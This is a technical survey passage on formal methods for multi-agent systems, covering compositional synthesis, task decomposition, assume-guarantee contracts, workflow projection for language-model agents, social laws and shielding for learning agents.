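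Write ψ₁ for "player 1 never moves into the dead end" and ψ₂ for the same condition on player 2. Nayak and Schmuck replace player 1's goal φ₁ with

ψ₁ ∧ (ψ₂ → φ₁),

and player 2's goal in the same way. Each player can now meet its new specification alone, whatever the other does. Any two strategies that meet the new specifications form a secure equilibrium, and the change excludes no run on which both original goals hold.

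Nayak and Schmuck use the idea of rational players only to find these specifications. The engineer who programs the components can make them comply, so no punishment is necessary. Nayak and Schmuck's method and assume-admissible synthesis each solve some problems that the other can't.

### One common specification

Assume-guarantee synthesis offers no protection when all components have the same specification φ. Conditions 1 and 2 become φ → φ, which is always true, so only the cooperative condition remains. Teams that want to build components separately for a common purpose need a different criterion.

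They can't usually ask for a component that guarantees φ alone. Cart A can't make cart B deliver, for example, so it has no strategy that guarantees the full requirement. But they can ask for a component that violates φ only when no other strategy would have satisfied it, given what the other components did. Finkbeiner and Passing (2022), in *Synthesizing Dominant Strategies for Liveness (Full Version)*, treat all of the other components' behavior as part of the input. A strategy s is dominant if, for every input sequence and every alternative strategy t, either s satisfies φ or t also violates it.

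Every dominant strategy is best-effort, but a best-effort strategy needn't be dominant. Suppose the requirement is that exactly one cart goes at each step. Always going is a best-effort strategy for A, because it is the only behaviour that works if B always waits. The same is true for B, and if both teams choose this strategy, the carts crash at every step. Neither cart has a dominant strategy, since the right action depends on what the other does at the same moment.

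Best-effort strategies do have the advantage that they always exist. According to *LTLf Adaptive Synthesis for Multi-Tier Goals in Nondeterministic Domains* (2025), they also adapt, achieving a goal the agent couldn't have forced before if the environment's behaviour makes it achievable.

Dominant strategies may not exist, but they give a much stronger result when they do. If φ is a safety property, dominant strategies for the separate components form a dominant strategy for the whole system. So if any set of programs can guarantee φ, the separately built ones do too. This holds because a run violates a safety property at a definite step, and nothing afterwards can repair it. If another set of programs would have avoided the violation, some component's output at that step was at fault. That component could have done better, so its strategy wasn't dominant.

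This argument breaks down for liveness. In Finkbeiner and Passing's example, two processes must each send a message at some point:

φ = F m₁ ∧ F m₂.

For process 1, sending immediately is dominant, because φ then fails only if process 2 never sends. Waiting until m₂ arrives and then sending m₁ is also dominant, because φ holds if m₂ arrives and would have failed anyway if it never does. The same is true of process 2. If both teams choose to wait, neither process ever sends, and φ fails even though each program passed its test. We can't identify a mistake at any step, because each process could still send later.

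An earlier remedy, called bounded dominance, limits the number of steps at which a strategy makes no progress towards φ. The engineer has to choose the limit. If it is too small, every strategy passes, and if it is large, synthesis is slow. Finkbeiner and Passing instead call a strategy delay-dominant if, compared with any alternative strategy, each step at which it makes no progress is matched by a step, at the same time or later, at which the alternative makes no progress.

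In the example, when m₂ arrives, process 1 is finished if it has already sent m₁, but needs another step if it waited. Sending immediately is therefore delay-dominant, and waiting is not. The test for delay-dominance depends on how an automaton represents φ, and it allows components to be constructed separately only if the automaton meets a further condition, which many liveness requirements satisfy. The worst-case complexity is no higher than for ordinary LTL synthesis.

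Some components have no dominant strategy because they rely on a decision that another team hasn't made yet. *Dependency-based Compositional Synthesis (Full Version)* (Finkbeiner and Passing, 2020) describes a self-driving car with an acceleration unit and a gearing unit, which must select the right gear after each change of speed. The best moment to accelerate depends on when the gearing unit makes mistakes, so no single plan for the acceleration unit is always best. The gearing unit does have a dominant strategy, which is to react correctly. Once its team has built the gearing unit that way, the acceleration unit's team can find a strategy that guarantees the whole specification.

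The method determines the order in which to build components by analyzing which outputs depend on which others. If two outputs depend on each other, it assigns them to one component. The two carts would share a component because each can deliver only by going at a step when the other waits, so neither can be built first.

### Agents in a business process

De Giacomo and colleagues apply several of these ideas to organisations in which software agents, typically based on large language models, take over decisions in a business process. Their framework, illustrated with the travel claim described earlier, separates three things a specification might contain.

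- The process specification Γ lists the steps and what may follow each one. For instance, an internal claim always goes to the manager next. These rules hold whatever the agents do, so an agent can only choose among the branches open to it, or do nothing.
- Each agent has its own goal: approval for the traveller, the right response to each claim for the expense handler, and a decision of either kind for the manager.
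- A global property φ is a system-wide requirement in LTL, such as that every approved claim is well documented.

The framework computes a set of strategies for each agent. The agent may use any strategy in the set, which leaves it some autonomy. The set depends on who makes the decisions and on what the agents assume about each other.

Under central control, one controller chooses a strategy profile that guarantees all the goals, however good or bad the documentation is. If no such profile exists, it chooses a best-effort profile for the combined goals. For the travel claim, it can choose the profile described earlier, in which poorly documented claims go to a manager who approves everything.

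With explicit assumptions, each agent chooses for itself, but the designer tells it which strategies to expect from the others. In the example, the traveller assumes that the handler approves well-documented claims and returns the rest for resubmission, and that the manager denies everything. The traveller's only sensible choice is then to send every claim to the handler. De Giacomo and colleagues describe this as guaranteeing approval, but that also requires assuming that the documentation of a returned claim eventually improves. Otherwise, the claim can go back and forth between traveller and handler forever.

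An algorithm can treat such a problem as ordinary synthesis by looking for a strategy that satisfies "if the others behave as assumed, my goal holds". The traveller can't use the football coach's trick of forcing the others to break the assumption, because an assumption here is a set of strategies that the other agents can follow whatever the traveller does.

Under mutual best effort, nobody supplies assumptions, and each agent expects the others to do their best for their own goals. If Σᵢ is agent i's set of allowed strategies, Σ₋ᵢ the sets of the others, and BEᵢ the best-effort strategies for goal Gᵢ, the sets must satisfy

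Σᵢ = BEᵢ(Gᵢ, Σ₋ᵢ) for every agent i.

The algorithm starts with all strategies and removes the dominated ones. This can make further strategies dominated, because each agent now has fewer possibilities to consider, so the algorithm repeats this until nothing changes. The result is the largest solution and gives every agent as much freedom as possible. If we required strategies that guarantee success instead of best-effort ones, there might be no solution or several. Giving one agent more freedom could then leave another with less, and De Giacomo and colleagues leave open how to choose between the solutions.

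In their account of the example, the traveller sends well-documented claims to the handler and poorly documented ones to the manager, because the handler would probably deny the latter. The first choice follows from the definitions, since a best-effort handler is certain to approve a well-documented claim. The second is less secure, because the handler's goal permits either denying a poorly documented claim or returning it, which makes both responses best-effort. If the handler returns the claim and the documentation then improves, the traveller may do better with the handler than with a manager who denies everything. Under the definitions, the traveller should therefore still be allowed to use either route for a poorly documented claim.

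The organisation requires every approved claim to be well documented, and whether this holds depends on the setting. The requirement can fail under both central control and mutual best effort, because a poorly documented claim can reach a manager who approves it. It holds when the traveller expects the manager to deny everything, since all claims then go to the handler. Under central control, if the documentation might stay poor, no profile can guarantee both that the traveller gets approval and that every approved claim is well documented. The organisation therefore can't solve the problem by picking a better profile, and somebody has to change the traveller's goal.

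Like synthesis, checking a global property and constructing a monitor are 2EXPTIME-complete in all three settings in the size of the process specification, the goals and any explicit assumptions. Checking and monitoring are only PSPACE-complete in the size of the global property, so adding to that property requires less additional computation in the worst case than adding to the agents' goals.

### Tracing a breach to one agent

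After each step of a running process, a monitor can use the allowed sets to check, for each agent, whether any allowed strategy could have produced that agent's part of the history so far. If none could, that agent is responsible for the breach. The cause is the agent's last move before the check first failed, because some allowed strategy still fitted the history before that move and none did afterwards. Under central control, the controller is responsible instead, and the cause is its last joint instruction to the agents.

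Suppose the handler approves a poorly documented claim. The process then ends, so nobody can deny the claim or ask for a resubmission, and the handler's goal can no longer be met. No allowed strategy for the handler includes this move, and the monitor would detect it immediately. If the traveller is supposed to send every claim to the handler but marks one as internal, the monitor would attribute the breach to the traveller.

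The monitor needs only the history of what happened, so it works the same way for people, conventional programs and language models. Once the monitor exists, checking a history takes time proportional to the history's length.

The monitor can't detect every failure. A handler who leaves a claim untouched for a year is not yet in breach, because an allowed strategy could still deal with the claim tomorrow. To catch such delays, the organisation has to replace "eventually" with a deadline. The monitor also reports nothing when agents keep to their allowed strategies but the result is still bad. If the traveller sends a poorly documented claim to the manager and the manager approves it, the organisation's requirement fails, but neither agent has violated its own specification.

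## Dividing a system-wide requirement into local tasks

The organisation's requirement for travel claims can fail even when no agent is at fault, because nobody derived the agents' goals from it. Engineers can reconcile local tasks with a team requirement in two main ways. They can take both as given and search for behaviour that satisfies them all, or they can derive a task for each agent from the requirement, so that the requirement holds whenever every agent completes its task.

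### Planning for local tasks and a team requirement at once

Nikou, Tumova and Dimarogonas (2015), in *Cooperative Task Planning of Multi-Agent Systems Under Timed Temporal Specifications*, study robots that move between the regions of a shared workspace. Robot k has a formula φₖ about its own movements, and the team has a formula φ about all the robots together. If rₖ is robot k's run and r is the combined run of the team, the problem is to find runs such that

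r satisfies φ, and rₖ satisfies φₖ for every robot k.

We can put the cart example in this form by giving each cart the task of going again and again, and giving the team the requirement that the carts never go at the same step. Any run that satisfies all three formulas also satisfies the full requirement, because a cart that goes alone always delivers.

Nikou and colleagues check each local formula on the robot's own run, because checking them all on the combined run can fail when robots take different amounts of time to move. Joining the formulas with "and" and checking them on the combined run works for the carts because they act in step. But when robots' travel times differ, the combined run gains a new position whenever any robot arrives somewhere. Suppose robot 2 must not be in the red region at two positions in a row. In one of the paper's examples, robot 2 reaches the red region at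 time 2.5 and its next region at time 4.5, so up to then its own run obeys the rule. But robot 1 arrives somewhere at time 3, while the model still counts robot 2 as being in the red region. The combined run therefore has two red positions in a row, which breaks the rule.

The solution has two stages. First, a planner takes each robot separately, translates its formula into an automaton, and combines this with a map of the robot's possible moves and how long they take. The resulting machine accepts exactly those runs of the robot that satisfy its formula. Second, a central planner combines all these machines with an automaton for the team formula. It searches the result for a run that repeats a loop forever and satisfies every formula, and reads off each robot's part.

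If the robots' tasks are of similar size, the work in the first stage grows in proportion to the number of robots. The work in the second stage can grow exponentially, because each state of the combined machine includes a state from every local machine. If each local machine has 100 states, two robots have up to 10,000 combined states and five have up to 10 billion. The planner must also record how long each robot has been making its current move.

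Local tasks can slow the team down. In another example, robot 1 has to recharge within 6 time units and robot 2 within 12, and they have to meet within 30. The planner has them recharge at times 6 and 8 and meet at time 14. They could finish everything by time 10 if they met first, but robot 1 would then recharge at time 9, after its deadline.

### Safe plans that a division excludes

An engineer can avoid the computationally demanding second stage if the local tasks alone guarantee the team requirement. For example, suppose cart A may go only at odd steps and cart B only at even steps. These rules ensure that the carts never crash. If each cart also goes again and again, the full requirement holds. The engineer can check each cart's program without knowing anything about the other's.

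However, the two rules exclude many safe plans. If A has twice as many parcels as B, it would be better for A to go at two steps out of every three. The engineer could write different rules for that case, but no pair of independent rules permits every safe plan. For example, either cart can safely go alone at the first step, but rules that let A go then and also let B go then would let them go together and crash.

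Sharing information can recover some of the lost plans. If A announces that it has three parcels, B can wait for the next three steps. So when we divide a task, we have to decide what each agent knows as well as what it does.

### Projecting a task onto each agent's events

*Synchronized Task Decomposition for Cooperative Multi-agent Systems* (Karimadini and Lin, 2009) starts from a task automaton. The automaton's states are the stages of the team's task, and its transitions are events that move the task from one stage to another. Each agent has a list of the events it performs or observes. An event is private if it is on only one agent's list, and shared if it is on several.

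To find an agent's local task, we project the automaton onto the agent's list of events. We remove all other events and merge the stages they connected, since the agent can't tell those stages apart. We then run the local automata together. A private event can happen whenever its agent's automaton allows it, but a shared event can happen only when the automata of all agents sharing it do.

The task divides if the combined automaton is bisimilar to the original, meaning each can match every move of the other at every stage. The table applies this test to four small tasks for the carts. Each cart's delivery is private, and the signal is shared.

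| Team task | What the local tasks allow together | Does it divide? |
|---|---|---|
| A delivers, then B delivers | deliveries in either order | no |
| A delivers, then the signal comes, then B delivers | only that order | yes |
| Either A or B delivers, but not both | both can deliver | no |
| Either A delivers, or the signal comes and then B delivers | only those two options | yes |

In the first task, A and B both have the local task "deliver", and B has no instruction to wait. The signal solves this because B's local task becomes "wait for the signal, then deliver". In the third task, neither cart can tell whether the other has already delivered. In the fourth, A makes the choice, because the signal can't come after A has delivered.

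Projection keeps every sequence of events that the team task permits, but it may also allow sequences that the task forbids. The rules about odd and even steps never allow a crash, though they rule out some safe plans. A designer who cares most about safety can use the odd and even rules as they are, but can't rely on projected tasks without checking for bisimilarity.

Karimadini and Lin give four conditions that are together necessary and sufficient for dividing a task between two agents. Two of them apply when the task offers a choice between two events, each private to a different agent, or puts one directly after the other. Both orders must then be permitted and allow the same continuations, so that the team does not depend on a decision about choice or order that no single agent can make.

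Another condition covers shared events that carry too little information. Suppose cart A may inspect a parcel, then both carts hear a bell, and cart B may load the parcel only if A has inspected it. The bell sounds the same whether or not A has inspected the parcel. A's local task is to inspect or not and then hear the bell, while B's is to hear the bell and then load or not. Together, these local tasks let B load a parcel that A never inspected. Using a different bell for each case would solve the problem. The last condition ensures that a local automaton with two possible transitions for the same event can't get stuck where the team task could continue.

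*Cooperative Tasking for Deterministic Specification Automata* (2011) considers the same problem for any finite number of agents. In *Communicate only when necessary*, Karimadini and Lin (2011) then asked how to repair a task that doesn't divide. Their method keeps the same events but adds some of them to more agents' lists, which in practice means adding communication links. It first deletes redundant links, then adds links where an agent needs to know about another's event.

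A new link can create new violations, so finding the smallest set of links may require an exhaustive search. But some set of links always works for a deterministic task automaton, because in the extreme case every agent knows about every event and each local task is a copy of the whole task.

### Training each agent on its own part

*Reward Machines for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Neary, Xu and colleagues, 2020) applies projection to agents that learn by trial and error. It describes the team's task with a reward machine, which here gives a reward of 1 when the task is complete and 0 before that.

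In the main example, agent 1 must reach a goal, but a red region blocks its way. A yellow region blocks agent 2, and a green region blocks agent 3. Each region opens when its matching coloured button is pressed, but the red button works only when two agents stand on it together. Agent 1 presses the yellow button so that agent 2 can reach the green one. Agent 2 presses the green button, and agent 3 can then join agent 2 on the red button so that agent 1 can walk to the goal.

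Agent 1's list contains only three events: the yellow button, the red button and the goal. Its projected task is to press yellow, wait until somebody presses red, and go to the goal. It doesn't need to know how the others press red. If we removed the yellow button from its list, its task would become "wait for red, then go to the goal", and agent 2 could wait forever for the yellow region to open.

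Neary and colleagues proved that if the combined local machines are bisimilar to the team's machine, a sequence of events completes the team task if and only if each agent's part of the sequence completes that agent's local task. A computer can check for bisimilarity in time proportional to the number of events times the total number of states in the two machines, though the combined machine can be large. If the check fails, the designer can add events to the agents' lists and try again.

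The agents then train separately. When an agent reaches a point where it would need a teammate, the training program simulates the teammate's part with a fixed probability (0.3 in the experiments). This avoids a common problem in team learning, where each agent must adapt to teammates that are still changing. During the real task, the agents must confirm shared events with each other before moving to the next stage.

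The theorem also gives bounds on the team's success. If Vᵢ is the probability that agent i completes its local task while the whole team is acting, and V is the probability that the team completes its task, then

V₁ + … + Vₙ − (n − 1) ≤ V ≤ the smallest Vᵢ.

If each agent succeeds with probability 0.95, the team's probability of success lies between 0.85 and 0.95 for three agents, and between 0.5 and 0.95 for ten. The lower bound applies when no two agents ever fail on the same run. Success rates from separate training can't simply replace the Vᵢ, because the simulated teammates in that training always do their part eventually.

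In a task where two agents had to meet and then go to separate goals, this method learned more than ten times faster than a central learner, although a method that gave each agent a menu of subtasks did slightly better. With ten agents, the new method succeeded, while the two other methods tested found no successful behaviour in the time allowed. The central learner couldn't run with even three agents, because it would have had to store about two billion values.

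The method assumes that agents don't affect each other's movements, and it covers only tasks that end.

The test for bisimilarity can also be too strict, because it includes sequences of events that could never happen. *Decentralizing Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Causal Information* (2025) relaxes the test by adding known causal facts, so the local machines have to match the team's machine only when both run alongside a machine that encodes those facts. For instance, if B's parcels are behind a gate that opens only when A delivers, the task "A delivers, then B delivers" can be divided without a signal.

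### When local contracts imply the global specification

Agents often affect each other physically. In a network of water tanks, one agent's pump may fill another agent's tank, so the second agent can't guarantee that its water level will stay within limits unless it assumes something about its neighbour's pump. The local specifications then become contracts, each pairing an assumption with a guarantee.

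A system can fail even though every component keeps its contract, if the contracts' assumptions are circular. Suppose cart A's contract is "if B never goes at odd steps, I never go at even steps", and B's is "if A never goes at even steps, I never go at odd steps". If both carts always go, both assumptions are false, so neither cart breaks its contract, but they crash at every step. Assume-guarantee synthesis avoids this by also checking the joint run of the two programs, but here we want a test that uses only the contracts.

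Kanno, Hoshino and Hatanaka (2026), in *Contract-Based Decomposition of Temporal Logic Specifications for Networked Systems under Arbitrary Partitions*, found a necessary and sufficient condition. Their global specification consists of a formula for each agent about its own behaviour. The designer divides the agents into groups. Each group plans jointly and makes assumptions about its neighbours outside the group. The global specification holds whenever every group meets its contract if and only if

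1. each group's assumptions allow every neighbour behaviour that meets the neighbour's own specification, and
2. the breakable assumptions form no cycle.

An assumption is breakable if the neighbour is physically able to violate it. We test the second part by drawing an arrow from group D to group C whenever D could break an assumption C makes about D, then checking that no path of arrows returns to its starting point.

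If there is no cycle, some group relies on no breakable assumption, so it must meet its specification. The assumptions of groups that rely only on that group then hold, and so on through the network. If there is a cycle, all the groups in it can break one another's assumptions at once, as the carts do. We can repair the carts' contracts by making A's promise unconditional. Only B then relies on a breakable assumption, and the two contracts rule out a crash.

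Researchers already knew that the condition was sufficient. Kanno and colleagues showed that it is also necessary, so a designer whose contracts fail the test knows that the contracts themselves need to change. Their paper also shows that the contracts are correct for every grouping if each agent's assumptions allow everything that meets its neighbours' specifications, and either only one agent makes breakable assumptions or all breakable assumptions are about one agent. The designer can then regroup the agents without checking correctness again.

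The test used a simulated ring of 12 agents, each with a pump and two tanks. Some agents had strict limits on their water levels and others had loose ones. The margin in the table is how far the plans stay within all limits in the worst case. A negative margin means some group found no plan with a guarantee.

| Grouping | Lowest margin | Longest computation (seconds) | Groups that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
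| Each agent alone | −2.18 | 0.34 | most |
| Three groups of four | −1.76 | 5.28 | one |
| Two groups of six | 1.24 | 27.28 | none |
| All 12 together | 2.83 | 161.89 | none |
| Groups of four, two, three and three | 0.82 | 5.44 | none |

Planning for a small group is quick, but the plan has to work whatever the neighbouring groups' pumps do. A group failed when an agent with strict limits received water from a pump outside the group. In the last grouping, the researchers placed the boundaries so that only agents with loose limits received water from outside their group. This gave a guarantee about 30 times faster than planning for the whole network, but with a smaller margin.

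The one assumption in the test that could be broken also had a measurable benefit. Agent 12's pump could run up to 1.5 volts above or below its normal setting, but agent 1 assumed it would stay within 1 volt. This assumption let agent 1 guarantee its own limits when planning alone, which it could not do otherwise.

### Contracts for teams with different abilities

A division of tasks is useful only if each part has an agent that can carry it out. Klukas and Neary (2026), in *Assume/Guarantee Contracts for the Compositional Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning of Heterogeneous Teams*, study teams whose members have different abilities, which the designer may not know in advance. In their example, a knight, a king and a rook move through a maze as they would in chess, and have to press coloured plates to open gates so that the king can reach a throne.

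On one route, the team must press the yellow plate twice. The first time, only the knight can reach it, by jumping over walls. The second time, the rook must press it while the knight stands on the blue plate. Ordinary projection treats "yellow plate pressed" as one event, so any agent assigned that event must track both presses. Klukas and Neary instead give each occurrence its own label based on the stage when it happens, so they can assign the two presses to different agents.

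This change also removes the need to search for a suitable division. For any deterministic task automaton with one final stage that remains reachable throughout, a small machine can be built for each labelled event. Each machine has three states: the event may still be needed later, the team can perform it now, or the team no longer needs it. Together, the machines reproduce the original task exactly.

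The construction adds the missing information to the local machines, so it is consistent with Karimadini and Lin's finding that some tasks can't be divided. For the task "A delivers, then B delivers", the machine for B's delivery also tracks A's delivery, because B must wait for it. B therefore still needs a way to learn that A has delivered.

Each contract states what part of the task to do, how long it may take, with what probability it must succeed, and how the team chooses the next event. Any agent that meets these terms can take the contract. The training algorithm repeats three steps:

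1. Choose a route, assign an agent to each event, and set success probabilities that are high enough for the whole team's target.
2. Train the agents that are furthest below their required probabilities.
3. Measure their success rates and return to step 1.

In the maze, the algorithm first chose the upper route. After about 940,000 training steps, the king succeeded at its first plate only 1% of the time, so the algorithm switched to the lower route and later gave two of that route's plates to the knight. After 2.75 million steps, the estimated success rates for the six events on the final route were between 0.98 and 1. Their product, about 0.96, estimates the chance of completing the route without a failure.

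On three other tasks, the method reached a 100% success rate in the final tests for all five training runs. Comparable methods took about 7 to 11 times as long to train. The finished teams were somewhat slower on some tasks, because the method works on one event at a time. It also assumes that idle agents don't get in the way of active ones. Only one cart would move at a time, which would prevent every crash but also prevent useful parallel work in a larger building. The success rates are estimates from test runs, so the guarantee for the team depends on their accuracy.

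### Projecting a workflow for language-model agents

Programs that combine several language models often have faults in how the models exchange messages. For example, two agents may deadlock, each waiting forever for a message from the other. In *Provable Coordination for LLM Agents via Message Sequence Charts*, Bollig, Függer and Nowak (2026) let a developer write one global workflow and then project it to a local program for each agent. Message sequence charts are a standard notation from telecommunications, with a vertical line for each participant and arrows for the messages between them.

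The workflow language has messages, actions, conditionals and loops. An action may be a call to a language model or software tool, or a decision by a person, and the theory makes no assumptions about the quality of its result. Every conditional and loop has an owner, the one agent that decides which branch to take or whether to continue the loop.

In one example, a planner writes a plan and decides whether it needs review. If so, it sends the plan to a reviewer, which sends a critique to an orchestrator. In either case, an executor carries out the plan and sends its result to the orchestrator, which writes the final summary. The reviewer and the executor can work at the same time, so the result may arrive before the critique. If the orchestrator processed messages as they came, it wouldn't know whether to wait for a critique. The projection therefore makes the planner tell the orchestrator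 whether it asked for a review.

Some workflows need such control messages. Suppose agent A tosses a coin until it lands tails, and agent B has to perform one step for each head. Only A sees the coin, so B can't know how many steps to perform unless A tells it after each toss. Karimadini and Lin's conditions identify the same kind of gap, but a designer who uses projection to event lists has to find the gap and add a shared event. Bollig and colleagues add the control messages automatically, so the projection works for every workflow that uses message types correctly.

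Proofs checked with the proof assistant Lean show that the local programs never deadlock, meaning that any partial execution can continue to a complete one. They also show that, ignoring control messages, every complete execution of the local programs matches an execution of the global workflow, and vice versa. The proofs only cover workflows that finish, so they don't apply if a loop continues forever or a call to a language model never returns.

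A developer can use this to protect the order of steps. If the workflow requires a person's approval before a payment, the local programs preserve that order. But the person may still approve the wrong payment, and the agents can coordinate perfectly while doing the wrong task.

An experiment in the same paper illustrates this limit. Language models from 2024 and 2025 had to write workflows that divided a calculation among three calculator agents, with a special rule for division by zero. The system checked each workflow before running it and allowed up to eight attempts. GPT-4.1 wrote a workflow that passed this check on the first attempt in all ten trials, but only six gave the right answer. The other four applied the zero rule to one part of the calculation instead of the whole, which gave −10 instead of 0. GPT-4.1 mini needed about four attempts on average and was right in nine of ten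 trials. Three smaller models never wrote a workflow that passed the check.

### Adding up the risk in pairs

Some requirements divide naturally into pairs of agents. A collision always involves at least two drones, so if no pair ever collides, the whole team is safe. When every pair has a small probability of colliding, we can bound the team's risk by adding up the risks of all the pairs:

P(any collision) ≤ the sum of P(i and j collide) over all pairs i, j.

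A team of n agents has n(n − 1)/2 pairs. Farooq and Iqbal (2026), in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, apply this count to simulated drones that have learned to send each other messages while searching for targets on a grid. They calculate that with ten drones and a risk of about 0.03% per pair, the 45 pairs would have a total risk of about 1.35%. This exceeds their safety limit of 1%, even though each pair is far below it.

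If the 45 risks were independent, the true probability of a collision would be about 1.34%, which is close to the bound. It would be much lower only if the same runs tended to produce several collisions. To keep the sum below 1%, each pair would need a risk below about 0.022%. With 100 drones there would be 4,950 pairs, and each would need a risk below about 0.0002%.

Farooq and Iqbal tested teams of five to seven drones. With seven, the pairs' risks ranged from 0.008% to 0.042% and added up to 0.41%, while simulations of the original drones gave 0.38%. With three drones, they could also analyse the whole team at once, which gave 0.10%, compared with 0.12% from adding up the pairs' risks.

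The sum is an upper bound only if the risks of the individual pairs are correct, and here they are estimates. The researchers replaced each drone's neural network with a simpler decision tree, which chose the same action 97.9% of the time. A pair's movements also depend on messages from other drones, whose behaviour the researchers estimated from 1,000 simulated runs. They put the possible error from this estimate at 0.08 percentage points per pair, or 1.68 points for 21 pairs, and write that the total would still be below the 1% limit. But 1.68 points alone exceeds that limit, so the agreement with simulations is better evidence than this calculation.

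The way researchers define a team's risk can also make it look small. Marzari and Marchesini (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, treat a team as safe if every agent satisfies its own constraint. For each agent, they estimate what share of the memory states it could plausibly have reached would lead it to take an unwanted action, and they report the figure for the worst agent. They can check each agent separately, so the work grows only in proportion to the number of agents.

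The probability that something goes wrong in the team can be higher than the worst agent's figure. If each of ten agents violated its constraint with probability 1%, the worst agent's figure would be 1%, but the probability of at least one violation could be as high as 10%. Separate checks also miss failures that no agent causes alone. Going is a normal action for either cart, so separate checks would not detect a problem with two carts that always go, unless the engineer had first given each cart its own rule, such as one going only at odd steps and the other only at even steps.

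## Rules and limits that bind every agent

The previous section's rules let cart A go only at odd steps and cart B only at even steps, which prevents crashes whatever goals the rival firms have given their carts. Each firm can write its own program without having to predict what the other's cart will do. In this approach, the designer restricts the agents' actions but not their goals, so that the system-wide requirement holds for any behavior the rules permit.

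### Social laws

Shoham and Teneholtz (1995), in *On social laws for artificial agent societies*, called such a set of rules a social law. One of their examples was a plan to put about 100 mobile robots in a building at Stanford University, with different people programming different robots. No single programmer could reasonably write all the programs and revise them whenever a robot joined or left. Without rules, the robots might have to negotiate or call a central controller every time two of them were about to collide. A rule that every robot keeps to the right of its path would prevent head-on collisions.

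A law that forbids all movement prevents collisions but also stops agents from reaching their goals, so a useful law must meet a further condition. In the formal model, for each action, a law lists the states in which agents may not take it. The designer also chooses some focal states, which an agent might start from or want to reach. The law is useful if, for any two focal states, an agent has a legal plan that is certain to take it from the first to the second, whatever the other agents do within the law.

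The odd and even rules pass this test for the carts if the state records whether the step is odd or even. Each cart can deliver at its next permitted step, and the other cart can't legally interfere. Under a different law, only B may go after A delivers, and only A may go in every other state. This law also prevents every crash, but A may legally wait forever, and then B never gets a turn. B has no plan that is certain to end in a delivery, so the law isn't useful.

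Shoham and Tennenholtz designed several traffic laws for robots on an n × n grid. In the simplest, for robots that can't sense each other, all the robots follow one loop through every square. They never collide, but a robot may have to pass through nearly every square to reach the one next to it. A better law, for robots that can detect their immediate neighbours, creates a network of one-way lanes, with priority at junctions for the robot that arrives first and special rules inside each block. If the robots are few compared with the size of the grid, a trip that would take n steps on an empty grid takes about 3n steps.

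Finding a useful law is NP-complete in the number of states, because an action may work only if the law forbids some other action, which another part of the plan may need. The designer therefore has to find one set of prohibitions that suits every step. The designer does this only once, before the agents start. Finding a law takes polynomial time if few actions can change any given state, the number of focal states is fixed, and agents can always use short plans that pass through a predictable sequence of states.

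Many alternative laws may be useful for the same system. Fitoussi and Tennenholtz (1998), in *Minimal Social Laws*, proposed choosing one that constrains the agents as little as possible. An agent whose abilities or goals change then has the most room to adjust without interfering with the others.

Later versions use alternating-time temporal logic (ATL), a simpler relative of the ATL* used to check the core. In *Synthesizing Social Laws with ATL Conditions*, Galimullin and Kuijer (2024) let a law depend on what agents can achieve. For example, a law could let a robot enter a junction only if the robots already there have a way to leave it. Checking whether a given law achieves its purpose takes polynomial time, but finding one that does is still NP-complete. Designers should watch for a gap in the definition, because a law that forbids every action open to an agent in some state lapses for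 that agent there, and the agent may then do anything.

A useful law ensures that agents can reach their goals, but not how well they do. Fernandez, Probine and colleagues (2026), in *Social Laws for Multi-agent Coordination in Stochastic Environments*, measure this in systems with chance and rewards. Each agent i first finds its best plan, assuming that all the others follow a simple default, such as standing still. Let Eᵢ be the expected reward of that plan. The system is α-robust if every agent i still receives at least αEᵢ when they all carry out these plans together.

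Without a law, each cart would plan to go at every step and expect one delivery per step, but the two carts would keep crashing and deliver nothing. Under the odd and even rules, each cart expects one delivery every two steps and gets it, so α = 1.

A stricter law tends to raise α and lower Eᵢ. For example, a speed limit of 10 miles per hour would make self-driving cars very predictable but very slow. If a strict law gives Eᵢ = 4 with α = 1 and a looser one gives Eᵢ = 10 with α = 0.7, the looser law guarantees more (0.7 × 10 = 7, compared with 1 × 4 = 4).

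### When an agent breaks the law

Unlike a Nash equilibrium, a social law may leave an agent with something to gain by breaking it. Shoham and Tennenholtz assumed that every agent obeys and left open how much harm a rogue agent could do.

The effect of a breakdown depends on the law. Robots on the long loop can't sense each other and must keep moving, so if one breaks down, the robot behind will drive into it. Robots that can detect their neighbours may stop when the robot in front has stopped, so a breakdown is more likely to cause a queue.

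Agents may also break a law on purpose, and *Mechanisms for Automated Negotiation in State Oriented Domains* objects that an agent might do better by doing so when everybody else obeys. *On stable social laws and qualitative equilibria* (Tennenholtz, 1998) therefore looks for laws that agents have no reason to break. It considers two agents who judge each strategy by the worst result it could bring. A law is stable if all of an agent's permitted strategies guarantee that agent the same payoff, and no forbidden strategy guarantees more while the other agent obeys.

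A law can be stable where a convention, which prescribes one exact action for each agent, is not. Take the earlier game in which one agent wants two switches to match and the other wants them to differ. Suppose the winner gets 2 and the loser 1, and either agent can also smash its switch, which leaves both with 0. If a convention fixes both switches, the loser knows it can win by choosing the other setting, so it has a reason to break the convention. A law that only forbids smashing is stable because an agent that obeys it is guaranteed at least 1, whichever setting the other chooses, while an agent that smashes its switch gets 0.

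Some games have no suitable stable law. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a law that secures the payoff from mutual cooperation would have to forbid defection, but each player could then guarantee itself a higher payoff by defecting.

Even a stable law may not protect the agents who obey it. A cart that deviates from the alternating profile by going at every step gains nothing but shuts the other out. Researchers call sets of rules designed with this problem in mind *robust normative systems*. Fernandez and colleagues define such a system as k-robust if it still works when k agents don't comply. The odd and even rules fail this test even for k = 1.

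*On Partially Controlled Multi-Agent Systems* considers a designer whose own robots obey the law while someone else's robot ignores it to improve its own performance. The designer can remove the incentive to break the law by making the law-abiding robots somewhat more sophisticated. For the carts, one way to do this is to program the permanent retaliation described earlier. A designer with more control over the system can block the forbidden actions instead of relying on threats.

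### Shields for learning agents

An agent that learns by trial and error will try forbidden actions unless something stops it. A shield is a separate component that either removes unsafe actions before the agent chooses or replaces an unsafe choice with a safe one. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) showed how to compute a shield from a temporal-logic requirement and a simplified model of the environment. The computation doesn't depend on how the agent learns, so the same shield works for a simple program or a large neural network. The main drawback of shielding is that somebody has to supply a model of which actions are unsafe and when.

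Computing the shield starts with translating the safety requirement into an automaton that enters a bad state when a run violates the requirement. An algorithm then finds every state from which the agents can avoid the bad states forever, and the shield permits only actions that keep the system within this set. The shield therefore sometimes has to act well before any harm occurs. For example, if a cart needs three steps to brake, the shield must prevent it from accelerating towards a wall while it still has room to stop.

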